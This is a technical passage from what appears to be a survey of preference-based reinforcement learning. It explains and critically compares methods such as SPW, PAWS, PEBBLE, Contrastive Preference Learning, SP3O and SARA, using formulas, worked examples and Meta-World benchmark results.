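The last row assumes a learning rate of 0.1 and a model that had scored the two segments equally. With a plain sum, each reward would rise by 0.05.

If the segment loses, the rewards fall by the same amounts, so the step most like the expert's gets most of the penalty. Over many labels this should even out, because expert-like steps appear more often in winning segments. But the formula works poorly when a single mistake decides the label. When the walking robot trips, it does something the expert never did, so the trip gets a low weight and little of the penalty.

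Gao and colleagues tested SPW offline with one demonstration. They avoided D4RL, which supplied the maze and locomotion data for *Preference Transformer*, because agents can get high returns there even with incorrect rewards. The table shows percentage success rates on eight Meta-World tasks, with results for 100 labels before the slash and for 200 after it. LiRE is the ranked-list method.

| Task | Plain reward model | LiRE | SPW |
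|---|---|---|---|
| Unplug peg | 33 / 28 | 35 / 40 | **45 / 63** |
| Close box | 2 / 2 | 17 / 26 | **47 / 41** |
| Sweep | 40 / 23 | 46 / 28 | **50 / 75** |
| Sweep into hole | 32 / 25 | 55 / 56 | **58 / 64** |
| Pull handle | 30 / 27 | **61 / 65** | 53 / 59 |
| Turn dial | 34 / 44 | 45 / **50** | **46** / 48 |
| Open drawer | 92 / 95 | 80 / 90 | **99 / 100** |
| Pull lever | 98 / 95 | 95 / 93 | **98 / 98** |
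| Average | 45 / 42 | 54 / 56 | **62 / 69** |

SPW does worse than LiRE at pulling the handle with either number of labels, and slightly worse at turning the dial with 200 labels. In the box task, its success rate falls from 47 to 41 per cent when the number of labels doubles. Each figure averages only five training runs, whose results typically differed by 10 points or more, so this fall and the smaller gaps between the methods may be due to chance.

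SPW also had an advantage over LiRE because only SPW had the demonstration. Among methods that had both a demonstration and labels, the closest competitor was D-REX, which creates extra comparisons by treating the demonstration as better than ordinary behaviour. It averaged 47 per cent with 100 labels and 45 per cent with 200, although with 100 labels it did slightly better than SPW at sweeping into the hole. Imitating the demonstration alone closed the box in only 18 per cent of attempts.

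The way the weights are used in training also matters. Gao and colleagues tried putting their weights into Hindsight PRIOR's redistribution penalty on three tasks with 200 labels. Success rates fell from 75 to 37 per cent at sweeping, from 59 to 33 at pulling the handle and from 48 to 38 at turning the dial. They think the extra penalty conflicts with the preference loss. This is plausible because the penalty pulls all the rewards in a segment towards the same sign.

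With 200 labels from experienced human annotators, SPW succeeded in 56 per cent of attempts at closing the box and 70 per cent at sweeping into the hole, compared with 19 and 39 per cent for Preference Transformer. Gao and colleagues didn't report the plain model's results on these labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much the weights help when people do the labelling.

### Weighting whole segments

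PAWS (Preference Learning with Advantage-Weighted Segments) first fits an advantage function A(s, a) to comparisons, assuming, as the regret model does, that people judge decisions. It then scores each segment σ as a whole, using the sum A(σ) of its steps' advantages, rather than judging single steps.

PAWS then looks for a distribution p over segments that favours high scores but stays close to the distribution p_D of the recorded segments:

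maximise the average of A(σ) under p, subject to KL(p ‖ p_D) ≤ ε

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and ε is the limit on that distance. The solution is

p\*(σ) ∝ p_D(σ) × exp(A(σ)/λ)

where λ depends on ε. A tighter limit means a larger λ and more equal weights. Finally, the policy π learns to imitate the recorded actions, with each segment's weight applied to all its steps. It maximises

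Σ_σ exp(A(σ)/λ) × Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

In the example with the walking robot, all four reward functions give segment A a score of 2 and segment B a score of 0. With λ at 1, PAWS therefore imitates A's actions e² ≈ 7.4 times as strongly as B's, whichever of the four the model has learned. Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the relative weights of equally long segments either, because it multiplies all their weights by the same factor.

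Choosing λ by hand is difficult. If it is too large, the policy imitates good and bad segments alike, and if it is too small, the policy learns from only a few segments. The designer instead sets an effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of segment i, and a program finds the matching λ. For segments A and B, n_eff is 1.3 when λ is 1, so the policy learns almost entirely from A. When λ is 4, n_eff is 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. In three Meta-World tasks with 500 comparisons, the best setting was 10 per cent of the available samples. With 50 comparisons a much larger share worked better, because 10 per cent left too little to learn from.

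### What PAWS gains, and from what

Taranovic and colleagues tested PAWS offline on ten Meta-World tasks, with ten training runs per task. They tried the advantage function both as a simple network that scores each step separately and as a transformer that takes in the whole segment. The table shows average success rates.

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 46.2% | 57.3% |
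| Contrastive Preference Learning | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| Offline learning from single-step advantages | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS, simple network | 50.8% | 78.3% |
| PAWS, transformer | 51.6% | 78.2% |

With 50 comparisons, the lead is small and PAWS loses on four tasks. Its two versions reached 40 and 44 per cent at opening a drawer, for example, against 54 for imitation and 58 for offline learning from single-step advantages. With 500 comparisons, it loses clearly only at opening the drawer and pressing a button, both times to Contrastive Preference Learning. In four locomotion tasks, one of the PAWS versions always had the highest average return, but the simple version did worse than imitation on the cheetah robot with 50 comparisons, with a return of 810 against 1,019.

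To test whether whole-segment weights were responsible, the researchers replaced them with weights based on each step's own advantage. With 50 comparisons, success fell from 51 to 40 per cent for the simple network and from 52 to 44 per cent for the transformer. With 500, it fell from 78 to 67 per cent and from 78 to 63 per cent. With 50 comparisons, the single-step versions did worse than imitation, which doesn't use advantages. Other methods make better use of single steps, and with 500 comparisons PAWS beats the best of them, Preference Transformer, by about 5 points, compared with 11 to 15 points over its own single-step versions.

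With single-step weights, success dropped sharply as segments grew from one step to about 16, and it stayed low beyond that. It was much more stable with whole-segment weights. The researchers kept the number of steps in the training data about the same by using more pairs when segments were shorter. They also trained an advantage function on 64-step segments and then used shorter pieces only for the policy update. Success fell from 78.2 per cent with 64 steps to 75.8 with 32, 69.9 with 16 and 64.3 with 8, which is about as low as with single steps.

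These results fit the theory that errors cancel out over a whole segment, but the makeup of the dataset could also explain them. Each task's recordings came from four policies, ranging from poor to expert, and each segment came from a single policy. Adding up more steps therefore also gives a better estimate of which policy was acting, even if the model cannot distinguish good steps from bad ones.

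The researchers also measured how closely the trained policies' ranking of actions within a segment matched the expert policy's, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none. The average was 0.22 for whole-segment weights and 0.05 for single-step weights. So PAWS succeeds largely without working out which steps were good.

The labels also suited PAWS. The scripted teacher scored segments by the probability of their actions under the expert policy, which is equivalent to adding up advantages, and PAWS assumes that segments are scored this way. The test with people is therefore valuable, though small. Ten labellers from outside the research team each compared 50 pairs per task, and each training run used one person's labels. On the door-opening task, the simple version of PAWS succeeded in 86 per cent of attempts and the transformer version in 82, compared with 77 for Preference Transformer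 and 74 for imitation. On the button-pressing task, the figures were 56, 57, 55 and 45 per cent, in the same order. The lead over Preference Transformer was statistically significant on the door task under one of two corrections for multiple tests, and well within the margin of error on the button task.

### Unequal weights or no single steps

Labels on whole segments leave the rewards of single steps ambiguous. Gao and colleagues weight the steps unequally because they object to the plain sum treating all steps alike. Taranovic and colleagues stop scoring single steps, since their objection is to doing so with a model that has learned only from totals. SPW's agent still trains on single-step rewards and does well, which suggests that such rewards are usable when something besides the labels helps to determine them, such as the demonstration in SPW or the world model in Hindsight PRIOR. PAWS's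 ablation is good evidence for not scoring single steps when no such source is available.

The best choice also depends on how much the quality of behaviour varies within a segment. PAWS works best when a segment is good or bad throughout, as in recordings of several people with different levels of skill operating a robot. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that it is less effective when a segment mixes good and bad actions, because every step gets the same weight. If a segment with 45 good strides and a stumble gets a high score, the policy imitates the stumble as strongly as the strides, and if it gets a low score, the policy learns little from the good strides.

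They expect single-step weights to do better on data made by adding independent random noise to an expert's actions, where good and bad steps alternate. They didn't test this, although earlier studies, including the one that introduced Contrastive Preference Learning, used such data. Their results may therefore understate how well that method does on the kind of data it was first tested on.

SPW should work better when a few recognisable moments decide the outcome, such as getting the lid onto the box, and when the demonstration covers the situations in the segments. If the robot can do the task in a very different way from the expert, a step's distance from one demonstration is a poor guide to its importance. No experiment compares SPW and PAWS on the same data. Both teams used a task of sweeping an object into a hole, but with different recordings and numbers of labels.

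Before choosing a method, a designer can measure how much quality varies within segments. One untested way is to take 30 existing comparisons, cut every clip in half, and have people compare the two first halves and then the two second halves of each pair. If both answers usually match the original label, quality is fairly constant within segments and PAWS is a reasonable choice. If the two answers often differ, the designer should use shorter segments or find a source of information about single steps, such as a demonstration.

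## Training the agent on the learned signal

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the agent on the reward model's scores, but these algorithms are designed for a reward that is fixed and correct everywhere. A learned reward changes whenever new labels arrive. It is also little better than a guess in states unlike any that people have judged, and an agent may exploit its errors there.

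Stored rewards can also go out of date when the reward model changes. On-policy algorithms learn from the current policy's latest behaviour and then discard it. Christiano and colleagues chose them because they cope better with a changing reward, but they need far more experience. Off-policy algorithms keep past steps in a replay buffer, each with its state, action, reward and next state, and learn from them many times. Each stored reward comes from whichever reward model was current at the time. Suppose an early model gave the walking robot 0.5 for each step of crawling, and later labels lower this to −0.5. If the old rewards stay in the buffer, they overstate the reward for crawling by 1 point per step. With γ at 0.99, the action value of crawling can end up 100 points too high.

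### PEBBLE step by step

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, solved the problem of old rewards in a simple way, and much later work on simulated robots builds on their algorithm. It starts without any labels. For about 10,000 steps, the agent gets a reward for reaching unusual states:

r_int(s) = log ‖s − s_k‖

where s_k is the k-th nearest neighbour of s among the stored states. A state at a distance of 2 from that neighbour earns 0.69, and one at a distance of 0.1 earns −2.3. The agent therefore learns to move in many different ways, and the first clips give people something to compare.

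The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. It shows a person pairs of segments, by default those whose outcome the reward model finds hardest to predict, and fits an ensemble of three reward models to all the answers so far.
2. It replaces the reward of every step in the replay buffer with the new model's prediction. The recorded states and actions are still accurate, so relabelling needs no new behaviour and no extra answers. Even the steps from the unlabelled phase become useful for learning the task.
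3. It trains the agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. SAC moves Q(s, a) towards r̂(s, a) + γ[Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)], where a′ is an action that the current policy might take in the next state. The term with α rewards the policy for staying varied. SAC then shifts the policy towards actions with high Q.

With 1,400 labels from an error-free scripted teacher, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward in three locomotion tasks. A version of the 2017 method that used PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm, did worse than PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels. PEBBLE also matched SAC in six Meta-World tasks. When Lee and colleagues removed parts of PEBBLE in a four-legged walking task, they found that relabelling made a large difference and that the unlabelled phase improved results further. That phase also helped the on-policy method in two of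 the locomotion tasks, so it is useful even without a replay buffer.

The researchers also labelled clips themselves, spending at most an hour on each behaviour. A one-legged robot learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, and a four-legged one learned to wave a leg from 200. In the 2017 study, a backflip took 900 comparisons, but that robot also had to land upright and repeat the flip. Labels can be better than a standard reward. For example, a two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's own reward got the maximum score by walking on one leg, whereas 200 human comparisons taught it to use both.

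### Getting more from the same labels

PEBBLE's label counts are now mainly of historical interest, because later methods often need fewer. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, added two ways of making extra training data for the reward model. The first is pseudo-labelling. The reward model predicts the answer for pairs that nobody has judged, and training treats the prediction as a label if the model is at least 99 per cent sure (99.9 per cent in some tasks). Under the Bradley-Terry model, 99 per cent corresponds to a gap of 4.6 between the two predicted returns. The loss becomes

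L = L(human labels) + λ × L(confident pseudo-labels)

with λ set to 1.

The second is temporal cropping, which cuts both segments of a pair to the same shorter length, with a different starting point in each, and keeps the label. A person who prefers one 50-step clip to another would probably also prefer 45 steps of it to 45 steps of the other. Cropping also makes pseudo-labels more informative, because the model may be less sure about the shorter pair than about the full one.

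With 400 scripted labels, SURF matched SAC trained on the true reward at opening a window, whereas PEBBLE needed 2,500. SURF improved on PEBBLE in all six Meta-World tasks tested and matched SAC in four. In a two-legged walking task with 100 labels, each addition helped on its own, and the two worked best together. However, when the model is confidently wrong, training on its pseudo-labels makes it more confident in the mistake.

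Cropping can also produce wrong labels. *STRAPPER* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2023) describes two nearly identical clips of a car driving smoothly, except that in one the car fails to avoid a pedestrian. People would judge them in opposite ways. If cropping removes the crucial moment, the label stays the same and the model learns to penalise smooth driving. Such pairs also push a half-trained model towards predicting 50 per cent, and its pseudo-labels then carry this tendency into later training. To counter this, STRAPPER takes the label from one pair, applies it to an unrelated pair, and subtracts the resulting loss from the total. These mismatched labels favour either side about equally often, so their loss is lowest when the model predicts 50 per cent, and subtracting it discourages that prediction. Kang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, though the technique can't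 restore a moment that cropping has removed.

Another approach is to improve the behaviour that people get to judge. RUNE, from Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives the agent a bonus for reaching states and actions about which the reward models disagree:

r_total = mean of r̂ + βₜ × standard deviation of r̂

with βₜ = β₀(1 − ρ)ᵗ, so the bonus shrinks over time. For example, three models might predict 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4, the standard deviation is about 0.2, and with β₀ at 0.05 the bonus starts at about 0.01. At the slowest decay rate tested, it falls to 37 per cent of that after 100,000 steps. After each reward update, the algorithm relabels both the mean and the bonus in the buffer.

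In six Meta-World tasks with between 500 and 5,000 labels, PEBBLE averaged 82 per cent success without the bonus and 95 per cent with it. Doubling the labels instead gave only 90 per cent. But each figure comes from five runs with very uneven results. On the door-unlocking task, PEBBLE with the bonus averaged 80 per cent success with a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would produce. Liang and colleagues also tuned the bonus and reported its best settings.

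Later methods changed other parts of PEBBLE. For example, S-EPOA changed the unlabelled phase, and SENIOR changed exploration. SENIOR outperformed PEBBLE by a large margin on Meta-World tasks, which suggests that the field has advanced considerably, although the comparison comes from the SENIOR paper itself.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline training, the reward stays fixed once the labelling is finished. A designer fits the reward model to the labelled pairs, uses it to score every step in the dataset, and runs an offline algorithm on the result. The agent can't try actions out, so if it overestimates the value of an action missing from the dataset, no new experience will correct the error. Offline algorithms therefore keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, where the reward model is also more likely to be right.

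Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), a common choice, calculates values only from actions in the dataset. It fits V(s) by minimising the squared difference between Q and V, with weight τ where Q is higher and 1 − τ where Q is lower. Say that the dataset contains two actions from the same state, worth 0 and 10. With τ at 0.5, V is their average, 5. With τ at 0.9, V is 9, close to the better action. IQL then moves Q(s, a) towards r̂(s, a) + γV(s′), and the policy imitates the recorded actions with weight

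exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

When α is 4, the agent copies the better action about 12 times as strongly as the worse one. PAWS applies a similar weight to whole segments.

This approach does well on the standard benchmarks with human labels. Across four locomotion and four robot-arm datasets, IQL averaged 84 with the tuned reward model from *Inverse Preference Learning* and 81 with the true reward. Gao and colleagues warned that an agent can score well on the locomotion data even with an incorrect reward, because much of its score comes from staying close to good recordings. The similar averages therefore don't establish that the learned reward was as accurate as the true one.

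A robot can also start training offline and continue online. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, first imitate expert demonstrations and then use comparisons to choose among policies that behave similarly to the imitated one. The permitted distance from that policy shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so quadrupling the demonstrations roughly halves it. They prove that the return lost during online learning approaches zero as demonstrations accumulate. This result is limited because the proof assumes an optimal demonstrator, so with enough demonstrations imitation alone would suffice.

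The starting data can also consist of comparisons. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* that old comparisons may be biased, miss the behaviour that matters, or come from a poor judge. Their algorithm turns these comparisons into probability distributions over the reward and over how the environment works. It then draws two guesses from the distributions, runs the best policy for each, and collects a comparison of the results. In two test environments, the algorithm found better policies than methods that trained only on the old comparisons.

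### Inverse Preference Learning

Training a reward model and then Q means learning two closely related functions. For a given policy, Q(s, a) equals the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. *Inverse Preference Learning* turns this equation around:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

averaged over possible next states. If Q is 10, V(s′) is 9 and γ is 0.9, the implied reward is 10 − 8.1 = 1.9. The method puts these implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts Q directly until they fit the labels. It alternates this with updates to V, as IQL does, so that Q describes a good policy as well as fitting the labels.

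Comparisons do not determine the reward's additive constant, so the implied rewards and Q can increase each other without limit here. A penalty on the squared implied reward prevents this. Without the penalty, the score fell from 74 to 10 on a dataset from a one-legged robot and from 60 to 5 on one from a two-legged robot.

On the eight datasets with human labels, the method averaged 79, compared with 84 for the tuned reward model. Its results varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 against 8.2. It also had fewer settings to tune and used 20 per cent fewer network parameters. But the policy and the implied reward keep changing together, which made training less stable on some datasets, and scores often peaked and then fell.

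### Contrastive Preference Learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, also do without Q. They assume that people judge by regret, so a segment's score is the sum of its optimal advantages. If the best policy is defined as one that balances return against staying varied, as in SAC, then

A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a|s)

The algorithm can therefore replace each advantage in the Bradley-Terry formula with the log-probability that the policy gives to the recorded action. Fitting the labels then trains the policy without a reinforcement learning step.

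For example, the policy might give the two actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in the other segment 0.6 and 0.5. With α at 1 and no discount, the scores are log 0.2 and log 0.3, so the predicted probability of the human's actual choice is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 40 per cent. Training raises the probabilities of the preferred actions relative to the others. It can't add a constant to every score, because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1.

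However, the policy could halve all four probabilities, move the freed probability to actions nobody recorded, and still give the label a probability of 40 per cent. Hejna and colleagues discourage this by multiplying the losing segment's score by a number below 1. If that number is 0.5, the original policy gives the label a probability of 27 per cent and the one with halved probabilities gives it 15 per cent, so the second policy has the higher loss.

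With one scripted comparison for every two segments, Contrastive Preference Learning beat IQL trained with a learned reward model in five of six Meta-World tasks. When the agent saw images instead of exact positions, the two methods did about equally well on most tasks, but Contrastive Preference Learning trained in 10.2 hours rather than 16.5 and had less than a quarter as many parameters. Its lead was larger when the script compared every segment with every other. For 2,500 segments, that means about 3.1 million comparisons, which people could supply only indirectly, for instance by ranking or rating the segments.

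With 100 or 500 human comparisons per dataset, results were mixed:

| Dataset | Reward model and IQL | Preference Transformer | Contrastive Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, half-trained and expert | 100 | 110 | 109 |
| Two-legged robot, early training | 72 | 77 | 48 |
| One-legged robot, half-trained and expert | 89 | 87 | 109 |
| One-legged robot, early training | 60 | 79 | 72 |

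Because they had so few labels, Hejna and colleagues first trained a model to predict people's preferences between whole segments, then used it to label many more pairs. This version therefore still needs a learned preference model, though it doesn't need a reward for each step. They suspect that the score of 48 is low because the labeller followed fixed rules instead of judging by regret.

### SP3O

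Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common way to train language models on comparisons, is a special case of Contrastive Preference Learning in which both segments have one step and start from the same state. For a language model, that state is the prompt and the step is the whole response. Adding the same words to a text also always produces the same result. But a robot's clips usually start in different positions, and the same action can lead to a firm step or a slip. SP3O (Assmus and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy online from comparisons in this more general setting, without a reward model or a value function.

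At each round, the current policy becomes the reference policy, π_ref, and produces several runs. The program cuts these into segments of L steps, pairs them at random and asks several judges about each pair. If a share p of them prefer segment 1, the estimated difference between the segments is

D = log(p/(1 − p))

When 40 out of 50 judges prefer segment 1, D is log 4 = 1.39. The algorithm then estimates how much better a new policy πₜ is than the previous one, πₜ₋₁, by averaging D × w over all pairs, where

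w = ∏ₖ [πₜ(a¹ₖ|s¹ₖ)/π_ref(a¹ₖ|s¹ₖ)] × [πₜ₋₁(a²ₖ|s²ₖ)/π_ref(a²ₖ|s²ₖ)]

The superscripts show which segment a step belongs to. The weight w corrects for the segments having been produced by the reference policy. If πₜ makes the actions in segment 1 twice as likely overall as the reference policy does, the pair counts twice as much. The probability of slipping doesn't appear because it is the same under every policy and cancels out. Training makes the actions in segment 1 more likely when D is positive and less likely when D is negative.

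A segment may win a comparison only because it started in a better position, which gives its actions undeserved credit in that pair. But the second segment is drawn independently, so it doesn't change the average direction of the update, and luck in the starting positions averages out over many pairs. Assmus and colleagues prove that the expected update points in the same direction as one based on full runs if the policy hasn't yet moved away from the reference and judges correctly estimate what follows each clip.

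Products of many ratios can become extreme. If every action in a segment becomes 10 per cent more likely, w is 1.6 for five steps and 117 for 50. SP3O therefore uses the clipped loss from PPO:

loss = −average of min(D × w, D × w_clip)

where w_clip is the same product with each ratio limited to between 0.8 and 1.2. The policy then has little to gain from moving far from the reference in a single round.

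### Segment length and results for SP3O

The best segment length depends on how much behaviour people can watch. If they watch N steps in total, the error in estimating a policy's value is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

(1/(1 − γ)) × √(L log(2/δ)/N) + γᴸ⁻¹ν

where ν is the largest error a judge makes about what happens after the clip. Longer segments reduce the second term, because the judge sees more and guesses less. But they increase the first, because the same viewing time covers fewer segments. With γ at 0.99, going from 5 to 50 steps cuts the second term by about 36 per cent and more than triples the first. In a cheetah running task, the best length rose with the viewing budget, as the formula predicts.

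Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O with segments of 5, 20 and 50 steps on three simulated robots. On each robot, SP3O beat three other methods without reward models when episodes were longest, using at least one of these segment lengths. It showed the judges as many steps as two of these methods (the third showed fewer), but it collected many more answers because its clips were shorter. With episodes of 1,000 steps and segments of 50, it used 900 pairs per round and 50 simulated answers per pair, or 4.5 million answers over 100 rounds. PEBBLE needed 1,400 answers for its locomotion tasks. The experiments include no method with a reward model, so they don't show that doing without one improves the policy.

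The language-model test trained GPT-J, a 2021 model, to produce less toxic text without changing the model too much. Each sentence was a segment, and a toxicity classifier provided the labels. SP3O reduced toxicity more than an online version of DPO for the same amount of change, and did about as well as P3O, the method it extends. When responses grew from 64 to 256 tokens, SP3O learned faster while the other two slowed down. Longer responses contain more sentences to compare, so SP3O again got more labels from the same amount of text.

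Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O needs labels throughout training, which limits it to tasks where feedback is easy to get. They suggest using AI feedback or a learned preference model, but the preference model could bring back the problems of a reward model.

### When an explicit reward is worth having

A reward model is most useful when labels are expensive and the agent needs a lot of experience. It can score millions of new steps and rescore old ones, whereas SP3O's comparisons become less useful as the policy moves away from the one that produced the clips. A reward can also remain valid when the robot changes. If the walking robot gets stronger legs, falling into a hole is still bad, so a new policy can train on the old reward. But an advantage or a policy also depends on what the old legs could do, so it may discourage jumping a gap that was once reckless to jump but is now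 sensible.

Designers can inspect a reward more easily than a policy. They can plot it over a clip, look for spikes where nothing useful happens, and check for loops of behaviour that earn a positive total reward. Inverse Preference Learning still allows this, because its rewards can be calculated from the Q-function. A policy from Contrastive Preference Learning gives only relative scores for the actions in each state.

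An explicit reward also makes it simplest to combine signals. A designer who wants the robot to save energy can subtract an energy penalty from r̂ and retrain, after setting the relative scale of the two terms so that neither dominates. RUNE adds its bonus to r̂ in the same way. With a method that learns only a policy, the designer would have to collect new comparisons that reflect the penalty or change the training objective.

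If none of this matters, Contrastive Preference Learning is a reasonable choice for a single task with a large fixed dataset, especially with camera images, where it saves the most computation. SP3O makes sense when a program can answer the queries almost for free.

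## Learned latent spaces, and labels that are wrong or disagree

Human labels contain mistakes, and people often disagree about the same clips, but most of the algorithms described so far treat every label as the answer of one careful person. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) cites a disagreement rate of about 25 per cent among labellers in language-model research. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels for a simulated robot hand turning a pen contradicted the task's true reward in 60 per cent of comparisons in one dataset and 55 per cent in another. Guessing would contradict it in about 50 per cent, so these people may have been judging something else.

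### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose people give the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever the clips show. A segment that should win a share p of its comparisons then wins

ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With an error rate ε of 0.2, an obvious winner still gets 80 per cent of the answers. As long as ε is below one half, the better segment keeps its majority, so enough labels will reveal the right order. But the errors multiply its lead by 1 − 2ε, so detecting a weak preference takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many at 10 per cent error, 2.8 times at 20 per cent and 25 times at 40 per cent.

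*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) supports this for very large datasets. Sampling answers at random from a Bradley-Terry model changed 33.6 per cent of 300,000 labels, but the scaling trend was the same as with clean labels, though the fit was slightly looser. The researchers suspect that more comparisons are needed to average out the noise.

Errors that depend on what the clips show don't cancel in this way. If most people mistake a fast stumble for a run, collecting more labels will only repeat the mistake. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) simulated several kinds of these errors. In some settings the errors severely reduced the performance of a leading method designed to resist noise, and in most settings ordinary preference learning with no protection against noise did better. Success against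 randomly flipped labels is therefore only weak evidence that a method will cope with people's mistakes.

### Encoders and latent spaces

An encoder is a function, usually a neural network, that turns a segment into a short list of numbers. A 50-step segment with 20 numbers per step contains 1,000 numbers, which an encoder might reduce to 2 or 64. The shorter list gives the coordinates of a point in a space called the latent space. The encoder is trained so that segments that are alike in some useful way lie close together in this space.

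When labels are few, the encoder can learn how the robot moves from unlabelled recordings, and the labels only have to show which regions of the latent space are good. Correct labels on neighbouring segments can usually outweigh a wrong one. If people have labelled different clips, an algorithm can still compare their answers using the clips' positions in the latent space. But all this works only if clips that lie close together are similar in the ways people care about. Two clips of the same stride may lie close together even though in one of them the robot narrowly misses a hole. Some latent spaces instead measure closeness by the time it takes to get from one state to another.

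Contrastive learning is a common way to train an encoder. It pulls together the points of examples that belong together and pushes other points apart. In a simple version, a pair at distance d has the loss

d² if the two belong together, and max(0, m − d)² if they don't

where m is a margin beyond which there is no more pushing. Suppose m is 1. Two good strides at a distance of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, so training moves them closer. A good stride and a fall at a distance of 0.4 have a loss of 0.36, so training moves them apart. Once they are more than 1 apart, their loss is 0.

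### SARA: rewarding similarity to preferred behaviour

Rajaram and colleagues use contrastive learning to avoid fitting individual comparisons. Their method, SARA, puts every winning segment into a preferred set and every losing segment into a non-preferred set. If the person called a pair equal, both segments go into both sets.

A first encoder turns each segment into a point. In every round of training, the algorithm randomly splits each set in half, and a second encoder combines each half into a single point. This gives two preferred points, p₁ and p₂, and two non-preferred points, n₁ and n₂. The loss for p₁ is

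−log [ e^(cos(p₁, p₂)/τ) / (e^(cos(p₁, p₂)/τ) + e^(cos(p₁, n₁)/τ) + e^(cos(p₁, n₂)/τ)) ]

and the other three points have matching losses. Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two points lie in the same direction from the origin, 0 if the directions are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity.

For example, take p₁ = (0.96, 0.28), p₂ = (0.6, 0.8), n₁ = (−0.28, 0.96) and n₂ = (−0.8, 0.6). The similarity of p₁ is 0.8 to p₂, 0 to n₁ and −0.6 to n₂. With τ at 0.5, the loss is 0.23. If n₁ were as similar to p₁ as p₂ is, the loss would be 0.72, so training would push n₁ away from p₁.

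After training, the encoder turns the whole preferred set into one fixed point, z\*. The reward at step t is

r_t = cos(z_t, z\*)

where z_t encodes the agent's behaviour up to that step. In the example, z\* might be (0.8, 0.6), which lies between p₁ and p₂.

| Behaviour so far | z_t | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Steady walking | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| Walking, then a stumble | (0, 1) | 0.60 |
| Walking, then a fall | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 |

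A single wrong label should do little damage because it changes only one member of a large set. In one dataset from a one-legged robot, some segments were labelled as preferred despite a low true reward, and the encoder placed them far from z\*.

### SARA with wrong labels

Rajaram and colleagues flipped some of the labels in six offline datasets, four from locomotion tasks and two from a simulated kitchen. They trained agents with IQL on SARA's rewards and compared them with agents trained by three methods based on the Bradley-Terry model. Two were Preference Transformer with and without a filter that drops the worst-fitting comparisons, up to 30 per cent of the total. The third was DPPO, which trains a policy from a preference predictor without a reward. The table shows scores averaged over the six datasets.

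| Labels flipped | Preference Transformer | With filter | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77 | 75 | 70 | 78 |
| 10% | 77 | 74 | 68 | 78 |
| 20% | 67 | 71 | 55 | 78 |
| 40% | 61 | 64 | 52 | 71 |

SARA's average score hardly changes with up to 20 per cent of labels flipped, while two of the other methods lose 10 points or more. This gap is weaker evidence for SARA than it appears, because the scores depend only loosely on the reward. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, Preference Transformer's rewards had an average correlation of about 0.01 with the true reward, yet its agents scored 67, compared with 76 for agents trained on the true reward. The correlations are better evidence for SARA, whose average was 0.49 with no flips, 0.37 with 20 per cent and 0.20 with 40 per cent.

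The flips were also random, and random errors average out. The researchers report a statistically significant lead over each method, but their test counts the results at the four error rates for each dataset as separate even though they share most of their labels, so it probably overstates how certain the lead is.

Encoding whole sets seems to matter. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, applying contrastive learning to single segments and then fitting a Bradley-Terry reward lowered the score on one dataset from a two-legged robot from 76 to 57. On datasets with many expert recordings, the two versions did about equally well.

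### What is lost when the pairs are broken up

Suppose a person judging the walking robot correctly prefers a limp to a fall and a run to a walk. The preferred set then contains the limp and the run, and the non-preferred set contains the fall and the walk. SARA will reward limping more than walking, though the person never said that and would disagree. A Bradley-Terry model doesn't have this problem, because it only has to score the limp above the fall and the run above the walk.

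With randomly chosen pairs, the problem shrinks as labels accumulate. A segment that is better than 90 per cent of the others has a 90 per cent chance of landing in the preferred set. But if a designer picks pairs of similar quality, as tends to happen when choosing by disagreement, good and bad segments land in both sets about equally often. SARA therefore suits random pairs, or ratings of segments as good or bad, which it can use without pairing.

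SARA also can't rank the segments within the preferred set. Its reward is highest for behaviour like the typical preferred segment, so an agent that runs better than any recorded segment may get a lower reward than one that runs like most of them. This may be why DPPO scored 108 and SARA 80 on one expert-heavy dataset with no flipped labels. Rajaram and colleagues recommend SARA for unreliable labels and accept that Bradley-Terry models can do better when the labels and recordings are good.

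### CLARIFY: a latent space for choosing questions

A latent space can also prevent errors by helping to pick pairs that people can tell apart. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, make use of the pairs that people skip because the segments look too similar. Their ambiguity loss is

L_amb = −(average distance in pairs with a clear answer) + (average distance in skipped pairs)

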